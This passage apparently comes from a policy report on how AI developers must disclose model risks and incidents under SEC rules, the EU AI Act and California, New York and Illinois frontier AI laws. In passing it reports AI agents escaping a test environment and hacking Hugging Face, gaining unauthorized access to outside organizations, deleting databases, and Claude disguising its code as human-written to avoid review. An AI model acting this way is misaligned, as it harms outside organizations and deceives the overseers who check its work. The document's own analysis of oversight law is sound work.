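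*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposed a similar reporting item for material AI incidents, including systematic model failures and major outages. It also proposed bringing large private companies back into public reporting. In SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), financial trade associations urged the SEC to rescind the four-day item, arguing that older rules already cover material incidents. According to the law blog freewritings.law, the associations also object that the deadline forces companies to report too early, and that investors may then sue over an incomplete account. This problem would probably be worse for AI incidents, since it can take a long time to work out why a model did something.

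### What reaches investors

Few AI incidents currently appear in company filings. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) started with 1,389 incidents dated from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn from media reports. They kept the 307 incidents in which they could confidently link an organization named in the record to an American company listed in the United States. These incidents involved 21 companies, with Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft accounting for 238 of them. Most of the excluded incidents involved private companies, organizations they could not identify, or people and groups that the database did not name.

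For each incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the following 12 months. They used search terms for the event or product, the technology and the type of harm, read the results in context, and recorded the most specific disclosure they found.

| Most specific disclosure within 12 months | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
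| Only a related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about the same technology or type of harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Even the general language matched both the technology and the type of harm in only 84 of the 278 cases. Two of the four incidents that companies specifically identified were expensive. Zillow spent about $304 million winding down a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes, and General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring adjustment at Cruise, its self-driving car company. The sample also included 70 incidents of misinformation or harmful content and 57 errors by generative AI, and companies used no more than general language for any of these.

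The exact counts are uncertain. A second coder disagreed with the classification of all three legal-consequence cases, and on review Chincholikar and Chawla decided that one of them did identify the incident, which would raise the number of specific disclosures from four to five. They also read the relevant filings in full for 40 incidents and found no disclosures that their searches had missed. But with a sample of 40, the searches could still have missed disclosures for about 7% of incidents. Across the 300 incidents without a specific or legal disclosure, that would be about 20 missed disclosures, three times the seven they found. Even then, companies would have disclosed fewer than one incident in ten.

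The study doesn't cover earnings calls, press releases or company blogs, and the database leaves out failures that never became public. The study also can't show that any company broke the law, because many of the incidents may have been immaterial.

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) set companies an easier test by checking whether they had disclosed the *type* of risk involved. They used language models to classify 1,901 incidents and the companies' filings before and after each one, and checked samples by hand. In half of the cases, the company did not disclose that type of risk before the incident or in its next regular report. The filings covered the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media or to democratic processes. For example, Alphabet's filings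 covered the type of harm involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type involved when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%.

### Harms that cost the company nothing

One would expect a test designed for investors to produce a gap like the one between 67% and 2%, because a system failure can drive away customers, while damage to the news media may never cost the company anything. The test is also weak on the largest risks, because shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion runs a 1-in-10,000 risk of an accident that would do $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $500 million, but the shareholders' expected loss is at most $5 million, or 0.01% of the company's value, which a reasonable investor could ignore.

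Defenders of the investor's test reply that harm to other people eventually costs the company money through fines, lawsuits or lost revenue. This sometimes happens. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study in which injuries at American mines fell after operators had to disclose their safety records in financial filings. A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over internal test results that it would never have put in a filing. Morrison (2026) describes a report on SEC enforcement against "AI washing", or exaggerated claims about AI, and on lawsuits over companies' AI products and statements. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can act against a company that misrepresents the safety of its AI, whether or not investors care. A regulator can also make a harm material by imposing fines large enough to turn it into a financial risk that the company has to disclose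 to shareholders.

Lawsuits usually come after the damage, and they need a victim with a loss worth suing over. When a harm is spread across a whole society, there may be no such person. Fear of lawsuits can also lead companies to write warnings too general to be useful. According to *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), the share of companies mentioning AI risk in their annual filings rose from 4% in 2020 to more than 43% in 2024, but many of the mentions were generic. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing a similar problem with cybersecurity warnings, which became a weaker guide to later breaches after SEC guidance in 2011 led companies to include them regardless of their own level of risk.

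Most of the legal rules would work just as well if materiality depended on what someone other than an investor considered important. To a hospital choosing the database agent, for example, the three deletions would be material at the conglomerate as well as at the smaller company. European sustainability reporting already takes this approach in part. Under "double materiality", companies report both the risks to their own finances and their effects on other people, although none of the reporting topics is specifically about AI. California's frontier AI law bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, even if no investor loses money.

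## European Union documentation rules

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks. It specifies which organizations should get information about these models and what facts each should get.

Article 53 requires the developers of these models to write technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request, inform downstream providers, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Annex XI lists what to tell the AI Office, and Annex XII lists what to tell downstream providers. These duties began on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures, and fine a developer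 up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Its chapters on transparency and on safety and security turn the Act's short lists into detailed instructions. The Commission reports in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* that most developers of the most advanced models have signed it. However, following the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", according to the objectives in AGORA's copy of the *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025).

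### Two lists and a public summary

Section 1 of Prighter's copy of *Annex XI* first requires a general description of the model: its intended tasks, the systems it can go into, the acceptable use policy, the release date, the architecture, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), the forms of input and output, and the license. The developer must also describe how it made the model, including the training methods, the key design choices and the reasons for them, the data and how it was selected, the computing resources, and the energy consumption. The developer must provide at least this information, but only "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", so the level of detail required is open to dispute.

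Prighter's copy of *Annex XII* repeats much of the general description. It leaves out training methods, design choices, computing resources and energy use, and adds practical details such as how the model works with outside software and the maximum size of an input. A company building a translation app, for example, needs to know how long a document the model will accept, but doesn't need to know the model's energy use.

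Neither Annex XII nor section 1 of Annex XI requires test results or known weaknesses, which is surprising because even the short model cards of Mitchell and colleagues included a section for test results. A developer whose model deleted three databases in testing could complete Annex XII without mentioning the deletions. Article 53 partly makes up for this with a general duty to give downstream providers a good understanding of what the model can and can't do. That duty probably covers the deletions, but the developer has to recognize that it does.

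Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from both lists unless the model poses systemic risk, a category for the most capable models. A company that becomes a provider by modifying someone else's model only has to document its modification.

The public summary of training content serves other readers, especially copyright holders. In the Commission's template, published in July 2025, developers list the types of data, their amounts in broad ranges, the main public datasets, and the names of their web crawlers. They also list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. A newspaper that couldn't tell from Anthropic's June system card whether its archive was in the training data might find its domain on such a list. A small local paper probably wouldn't, and the list doesn't show which articles the developer took. In August 2026, Euractiv's *L'UE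 demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that many developers had provided only sketchy information about their training data, or none.

### Who gets which fact

The Code's Transparency chapter includes a template, the *Model Documentation Form*, for the information listed in Annex XII and section 1 of Annex XI. In IBF Solutions' copy of the form, three columns of boxes show whether each item is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. The national authorities are the agencies in each member state that supervise, among other things, high-risk products built on these models.

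| Fact | AI Office, on request | National authorities, on request | Downstream providers, automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of developer and model, release dates, any earlier model it modifies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evidence that a copy of the model is authentic | Yes | Yes | No |
| General description of the architecture | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Design of the model, with reasons | Yes | Yes | No |
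| Types of input and output | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum size of inputs and outputs | Yes | No | Yes |
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | Range | Range |
| Distribution channels | Those used in the EU, with level of access | Same as AI Office | Those open to downstream providers |
| License | Link, or statement that none exists | Same as AI Office | Type of license |
| Other assets on offer, such as training code | Yes | No | Yes |
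| Acceptable use policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intended or prohibited uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Systems the model is suited or unsuited to | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Means of integration, required hardware and software | No | No | Yes |
| Training process and reasons for key choices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Type and provenance of data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cleaning and processing of data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
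| How the developer obtained and selected data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fields, regions and languages the data covers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amount of data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | No |
| Measures to detect unsuitable or biased data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training time | Days, and days of hardware use | Range | No |
| Computing power used in training | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
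| Energy used in training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Computing power used to run a benchmark task | Yes | Yes | No |

Authorities receive the information on the form only if they request it. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Transparency Chapter*, a request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only items that are "strictly necessary" for the authority's work at the time. National authorities must go through the AI Office. The AI Office may therefore have none of this information on the day a model is released. The developer must still have it ready by that day and must keep old versions for ten years after the model goes on the market. This should at least prevent the problem Winecoff and Bogen described, in which a developer forgets its own model's history.

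The form is strictest about quantities. The AI Office gets the training computation to two significant figures, while a national authority gets only the order of magnitude, so it couldn't distinguish 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations from 9.5 × 10²⁵. The AI Office has good reason to want the more precise figure, because the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Downstream providers get only a range for the number of parameters, such as 100 billion to 500 billion. Annex XII lists the "number of parameters", so a downstream provider could argue that the Act entitles it to more than the form provides.

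The requirements for descriptions are much looser. The form recommends lengths for 15 written answers, which add up to about 3,000 words, and only about 1,100 of those would reach a downstream provider. It recommends 20 words for the architecture and gives the example "a transformer architecture", which describes nearly every large language model. A developer may list either intended or prohibited uses. The form has six boxes for data provenance, including web crawling, user data and synthetic data. A developer with a varied mixture could tick all six and reveal little more than Anthropic did in its June card.

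Some of the looseness is sensible. The item on bias requires the developer to describe the methods, "if any", that it used on its training data, so "none" is a complete and very informative answer. Legislators could hardly have prescribed the methods, since they change every year.

The division of information between readers is harder to defend. A hospital that wants to know whether the training data represents patients like its own would look for the fields, regions and languages the data covers. The form has a 200-word answer on this, but only the authorities receive it. The hospital's supplier, as a downstream provider, can ask the developer for further information it needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. Under the Code, the developer should reply within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances. This works well when the supplier can see what is missing, such as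 the makeup of the data, but a supplier that has never heard of failures like the three deletions doesn't know to ask about them.

### What the most capable models add

Developers of models with systemic risk must also comply with section 2 of *Annex XI*, which requires a detailed description of the evaluation strategies and results, including the criteria, the metrics and the method for finding limitations. Where applicable, they must also describe adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), changes such as fine-tuning, and how the software components fit together.

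A developer that reported only three of its ten tests could try to argue that it had provided "evaluation results", since the annex doesn't specify *all* results. The Code's Safety and Security chapter is stricter and requires signatories to give the AI Office a Model Report with all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks. They must also explain how they ran and scored each evaluation, and how hard they tried to bring out the model's full abilities. Leaving out the other seven tests would violate the Code if they concerned a systemic risk.

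Developers must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection prevents cherry-picking of the kind OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-4 card, but a small random sample is likely to miss rare failures. If 3 of 2,000 runs went badly wrong, five random samples would have less than a 1% chance of including any of them. The AI Office would need about 1,260 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The Code addresses this by also requiring developers to add any run that materially affects the understanding of a risk, even if it wasn't drawn at random, and by letting the AI Office ask for more samples.

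The Model Report also describes the model, how people use it and how the developer intends it to behave. It covers the protections against misuse and theft, including their limits, and contains reports by outside evaluators. Developers report serious incidents separately, under different deadlines.

The most unusual section gives the developer's reasons for proceeding. The developer must justify in detail why the remaining systemic risk is acceptable, including the safety margin it allowed for error. It must also explain how it made the decision and whether outside evaluators' views played a part. Finally, it must name the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, which are possible defeaters in Pollock's terms. For example, if the justification depends on a classifier that blocks dangerous biology questions, one such condition would be that someone publishes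 a reliable way around the classifier. The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification has been materially undermined.

The Code requires developers to define and justify criteria for acceptable risk, but it doesn't set a maximum risk that applies to everyone. This is the weak point, because two developers could reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models and both submit complete reports.

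Unlike the form, the Model Report goes to the AI Office without a request, by the time the developer puts the model on the market. The developer may send it up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers that the developer is acting in good faith and the developer promptly sends an interim report with its reasons for proceeding. The AI Office gets the full text, except for redactions that national security law requires. The Code requires the developer to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and the developer may remove sensitive details from it.

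Measure 10.1 of the same chapter requires signatories to keep the records behind the Model Report. They must describe the model's architecture in detail, beyond the 20 words in the form, along with its integration into larger systems as far as they know it, their evaluations and their safety measures. They must also record the key decisions in their risk assessment, and their reasons for choosing one method over another where they rely on it to comply. The AI Office sees these records only if it asks. It could use them to check, for instance, whether the developer chose a safety margin in the Model Report before the tests or after seeing the scores.

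### High-risk systems

Separate rules apply to high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 11 requires the company that provides such a system to write technical documentation before putting the system on the market and to keep the documentation up to date. Annex IV lists the required contents, including the system's purpose and design, its data, its foreseeable risks, the arrangements for human oversight, and the plan for monitoring it in use. Annex IV's testing requirements are much more specific than those in Annex XII and include dated and signed test reports and the system's accuracy for the particular groups of people it is meant for. These rules do not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. Under the amended *Article 113*, they take effect on December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring,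 and on August 2, 2028 for products under Annex I, such as medical devices. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* gives the same dates. The amendments also simplify documentation for small and some mid-sized companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information". Developers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their additional duties.

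Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, described the subjects of the questions to Euractiv two days later. The Commission asked about security, specifically how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked about external evaluation, including how much access outside testers get and what developers do with outside safety recommendations, and about how developers monitor the use of a model after release. The Commission sent these questions to only some developers of the most advanced models because it had already been talking closely with others. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. It chose companies that had not published the training summary or had not answered informal questions.

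Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies had received requests about safety, security and training, but did not separate the two groups. Mätzler's account of extra questions for some developers fits Euractiv's version better. A Model Report should already cover security and outside evaluation, so the AI Office presumably wanted more detail or wanted to check what it had been told.

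In October, news reports tied the requests to two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Both companies had told the Commission before the public knew, and an official said in July that it might "follow up more formally", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems*. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office then judged the documents the two companies had volunteered to be insufficient. Constantin (2026) repeated this claim in *'AI must remain under human direction'* without independent confirmation. It fits the Commission's stated policy of starting with informal dialogue and using formal powers where dialogue isn't enough. Constantin did not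 report which facts were missing, so outsiders can't tell whether the two companies had left out something on the Act's lists or the AI Office needed something the lists don't cover.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic got new requests in the fall. On October 9, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from both after several cyberattacks. But the three subjects Virkkunen named in a speech on October 14 were the same as in August, so the reported demands may have been the August requests.

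The legal step was a request for information, a power set out in the European Commission's text of *Article 91*. Constantin, among others, called this an investigation, and in the ordinary sense of the word it certainly was. Proceedings that can end in a fine are a separate step under Article 5 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), and the Commission may request information before opening them. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) notes that the Euronews report contained no conclusion that either company had broken the Act.

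Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documentation the Act requires or any other information it needs to assess compliance, whereas a reader of a system card can't choose what the company addresses. The Commission must specify what it wants, set a deadline, and mention the fines for "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" answers. A company remains responsible even if its lawyers answer on its behalf. If it ignores the request, the Commission can send another and then fine it for not responding, according to Euractiv. This is much stricter than the American rule on pure omissions.

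The regulator still has to ask the right question. If it asks how many outside organizations tested a model before release, "three" is a complete answer, even if each had the model for only two days. A regulator that already suspected a rushed evaluation would also ask how long each one had access.

The lawyer Barry Scannell, whom Bot Mutiny quotes from the Euronews report, disputes that the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development, and both models were being tested before release. Scannell called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent as put into service because it escaped during development. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

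Scannell's reading of the exemption seems more natural, but the requests would probably stand even if it is correct. OpenAI and Anthropic both have other models on the EU market, and the questions about security, outside evaluation and monitoring also apply to those. The dispute matters more for whether the Commission could fine a company for the escape itself.

### What confidentiality protects

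Article 78 of the Act requires authorities to keep the information they receive confidential, including trade secrets and intellectual property, and to secure it against cyberattack. This protection leaves developers with less justification for withholding facts from the AI Office, and Article 91 contains no exception for trade secrets. Downstream providers are in a weaker position because the Code lets developers protect trade secrets when answering these providers' extra questions. If a secret training method explains a failure, the AI Office can obtain the details, but the company building on the model may not be able to.

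The protection has limits. If the Commission opens proceedings and sends a developer its preliminary findings, the developer can ask to see the evidence, which may include other companies' documents. Under the implementing regulation, the developer gets the documents mentioned in the findings with business secrets removed. A small number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the whole file unredacted, apart from material such as the Commission's internal papers. They may not pass the contents on to the developer, and they must tell the Commission if, within three years after the investigation, they go to work for the developer or another company in the same markets. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from them. The Commission may also disclose information it needs to prove a violation.

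Anyone who volunteers documents for such proceedings agrees to this access. That could discourage an outside evaluator from handing over notes on a developer it hopes to work with again.

Confidentiality also keeps most of the documentation from the people a model affects. The Code encourages developers to consider publishing parts of the form but doesn't require it. For example, a rejected job applicant has no right under Article 53 to learn how the developer of the underlying model checked its training data for bias, although the developer must have that information on file.

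## California's frontier AI law and the New York and Illinois laws

Most of the documentation the EU requires goes to regulators and business customers, whereas California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) relies more on publication. The act took effect on January 1, 2026, and succeeds a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists what legislators dropped, including yearly outside audits, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and a duty to disclose testing. After the veto, an expert report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach in which developers would choose and publish their own safety practices and the state would check. New York and Illinois have since copied most of SB 53's wording.

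### Who has to write what

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Later training counts too, so a developer that used 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and 3 × 10²⁵ to refine it has a frontier model. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a frontier model. It is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

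Revenue is a rough guide to how dangerous a company's models might be. A start-up that raised $5 billion from investors but had only $50 million in sales last year doesn't count as a large developer under SB 53, however powerful its model. It must publish a short report on the model, but not a safety framework or test results. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so the law sets no fine for the start-up even if it hides an incident.

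Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help to someone making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
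- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that is readily available elsewhere, from lawful federal activity, and from other software if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage, so the definition omits the main loss in securities cases. It also omits many smaller harms, such as biased hiring or the three deleted databases.

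| Document | Who writes it | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Kept up to date, with a review at least once a year | The public |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with extra contents for large ones | By the release of a new or substantially modified model | The public |
| Summary of risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
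| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |

### The safety framework

The framework is the developer's written plan for managing catastrophic risk. It must describe how the developer approaches ten matters:

1. following national and international standards and industry best practices;
2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assessing whether a model has reached them;
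3. reducing the risks that these assessments find;
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report;
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that a model learns in training) from theft and tampering;
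8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. making sure that the company follows its own procedures;
10. managing the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The list specifies the topics, but the developer decides what to write about each one. For instance, a framework has to address outside testing, but the developer could write that it uses outside testers "where appropriate".

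A large developer must comply with the framework it publishes, and the state can fine it for failing to do so. This gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep the commitments vague. A commitment such as "We assess biological risks before release" is hard to break, while "We run ten tests and hold the model back if any of them finds the capability" is far more informative but also gives the state something to enforce.

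A developer can also change its promises. It has 30 days after making a material change to publish it with a justification, so it could apparently relax a threshold on June 1, release a model on June 2, and explain the change on July 1. But it would have to publish the transparency report with the model, and an attentive reader might notice the relaxed threshold there.

### The transparency report

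Every frontier developer must give its website, a way for people to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Like the EU's Annex XII, the list does not include test results or known weaknesses.

Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments under the framework, the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, and anything else they did to follow the framework for that model. They may put this information in a system card.

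The more a large developer promises in its framework, the more it has to disclose later. If the framework calls for ten tests of a dangerous capability, a report that covers only three of them is incomplete because it doesn't summarize the results of the rest. But if the framework calls for three tests and staff choose to run seven more, the list doesn't clearly require the report to mention the additional tests.

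A developer does not need to produce a transparency report for a model it keeps inside the company, because the duty begins when it makes the model available to others for purposes other than development or evaluation. The confidential summaries of internal risk partly fill this gap, but they cover "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a developer that made no assessment would have nothing to send. It would probably be violating its framework, though, which must explain how the developer assesses that risk.

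### What a developer may leave out

SB 53 bans frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. A statement is exempt only if it was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest but careless claim can still break the law. SB 53 doesn't define "materially". In securities law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, and courts will have to decide whose judgment to use instead under SB 53.

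A developer could therefore break the law by writing "Three tests found no dangerous capability" if the tests concerned biological weapons and it knew that four other tests had found the capability. A large developer that published nothing about its tests would not be making a misleading statement, but its report would lack a required summary. A smaller frontier developer could lawfully publish nothing about its tests.

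A developer may remove information from a published document only if this is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. For example, it might write that it cut two paragraphs on its biology classifier because they would help people evade the classifier. The developer must keep the unredacted information for five years, but it doesn't have to send it to anyone.

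Under these rules, readers at least know that something is missing. However, the rules apply only to information that a developer removes from a document, and the law requires summaries. A developer that publishes a two-page summary of a 40-page assessment hasn't redacted anything, so it doesn't have to explain what it left out.

State officials would need the full assessment to check the summary. The European Commission can demand it, but SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to do so. The attorney general can investigate under other laws, and employees who work on these risks can report violations. SB 53 protects those employees from retaliation and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel.

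### What counts as a critical safety incident

The definition has four clauses, and an event has to satisfy only one of them.

The first covers unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, if this results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign government steals the weights of a developer's best model, this clause doesn't require a report until someone is injured or killed. SB 53's whistleblower section has a broader version that includes property damage, but that version helps determine which employees are protected and doesn't affect what developers must report.

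The second clause covers harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". This most naturally means that the harm must reach the threshold for catastrophic risk, so a cyberattack that caused $900 million in damage and injured nobody would not qualify.

The third clause covers loss of control of a frontier model, again only if it causes death or bodily injury. An agent that escapes and breaks into another company's servers doesn't meet this clause if it causes no injury, and officials found that the Hugging Face incident fell below the law's threshold.

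Only the fourth clause can apply before any harm has happened. It requires that a model use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. A test of hacking skill isn't designed to elicit deception, so a model that deceived its monitors during such a test could still trigger the clause. The increased-risk condition is the hardest to apply. When Claude tried to pass its code off as a human's to avoid a second review, it was using deception to try to get around a control, but one skipped code review probably doesn't show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer makes this judgment first and sends no report if it decides the condition isn't met.

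A report must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use. The law doesn't specifically require the name of the model, the cause, the people affected or the developer's response. It also doesn't require the date of discovery, even though the deadline runs from that date, so an official may be unable to tell from a complete report whether it arrived on time.

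Developers ordinarily have 15 days after discovering an incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. A developer that learns more after filing may amend its report but doesn't have to. Members of the public can also report incidents to the Office. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and the public will get only anonymized, aggregated information in a yearly report starting in 2027. The yearly report may reveal very little if there are only two or three incidents that year.

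An event below the threshold can still lead to a lawsuit. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance statutes, which don't depend on SB 53's definition of an incident. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its experimental tests were strictly controlled, but missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations.

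### What New York and Illinois changed

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, after agreeing on amendments with the legislature. She objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the original bill would have banned releasing models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amended version, which became law in March 2026, has no such ban and much lower fines.

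Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini. All three states define a critical safety incident the same way, and their rules on misleading statements and redaction are almost identical.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Mostly January 1, 2027, but January 1, 2028 for frameworks and audits |
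| Framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" ten topics | Describes "in detail" how it "handles" them | Same as California |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline for imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Incident reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
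| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, for large developers |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |

These fines are small by EU standards. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the EU's 3% ceiling would be $300 million.

New York and Illinois count the 72 hours from slightly different points. Illinois counts from when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) allows 72 hours from that point "or" from a determination that an incident has occurred. Suppose engineers find convincing logs on a Monday morning, but a committee takes until the following week to decide that the event qualifies. In Illinois, the report is due on Thursday morning. In New York, the developer might argue that the 72 hours began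 with the committee's decision, although that reading would largely defeat the purpose of the earlier deadline.

New York's most important addition may be the words "in detail." Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the new office can write rules to implement the law. It can also consider requiring developers to provide more information after incidents or to send it their frameworks. SB 53 gives California's agencies no comparable power over the contents of a framework. California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer every year but can only recommend changes to the legislature.

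Illinois requires the outside audit that California dropped. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire a qualified auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises without taking notes. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. It must also keep the full report for the life of the model plus five years, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms.

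An auditor with this access could find seven tests that a developer had left out of its summary. But the auditor assesses whether the developer complied with the law, including its own framework. If that framework commits the developer only to testing "where appropriate", the auditor has little to check, and the developer could pass the audit with a dangerous model.

### Whether federal law overrides them

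Congress does not appear to have passed a law that overrides these three state laws. A bipartisan House draft would have suspended state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes the state rules as in tension with the Trump administration's push for a single national law.

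SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. All three states would also let developers report incidents under federal rules instead, if the state designates those rules as at least as strict as its own. New York would still require a copy of each report, and Illinois would accept only federal rules that also require outside audits.

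### How much detail to require

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, discusses the choices that California still has to make, including which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how to sort through information about incidents. Some members of the report's writing and advisory groups have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and California's Office of Emergency Services, organizations that these choices will affect.

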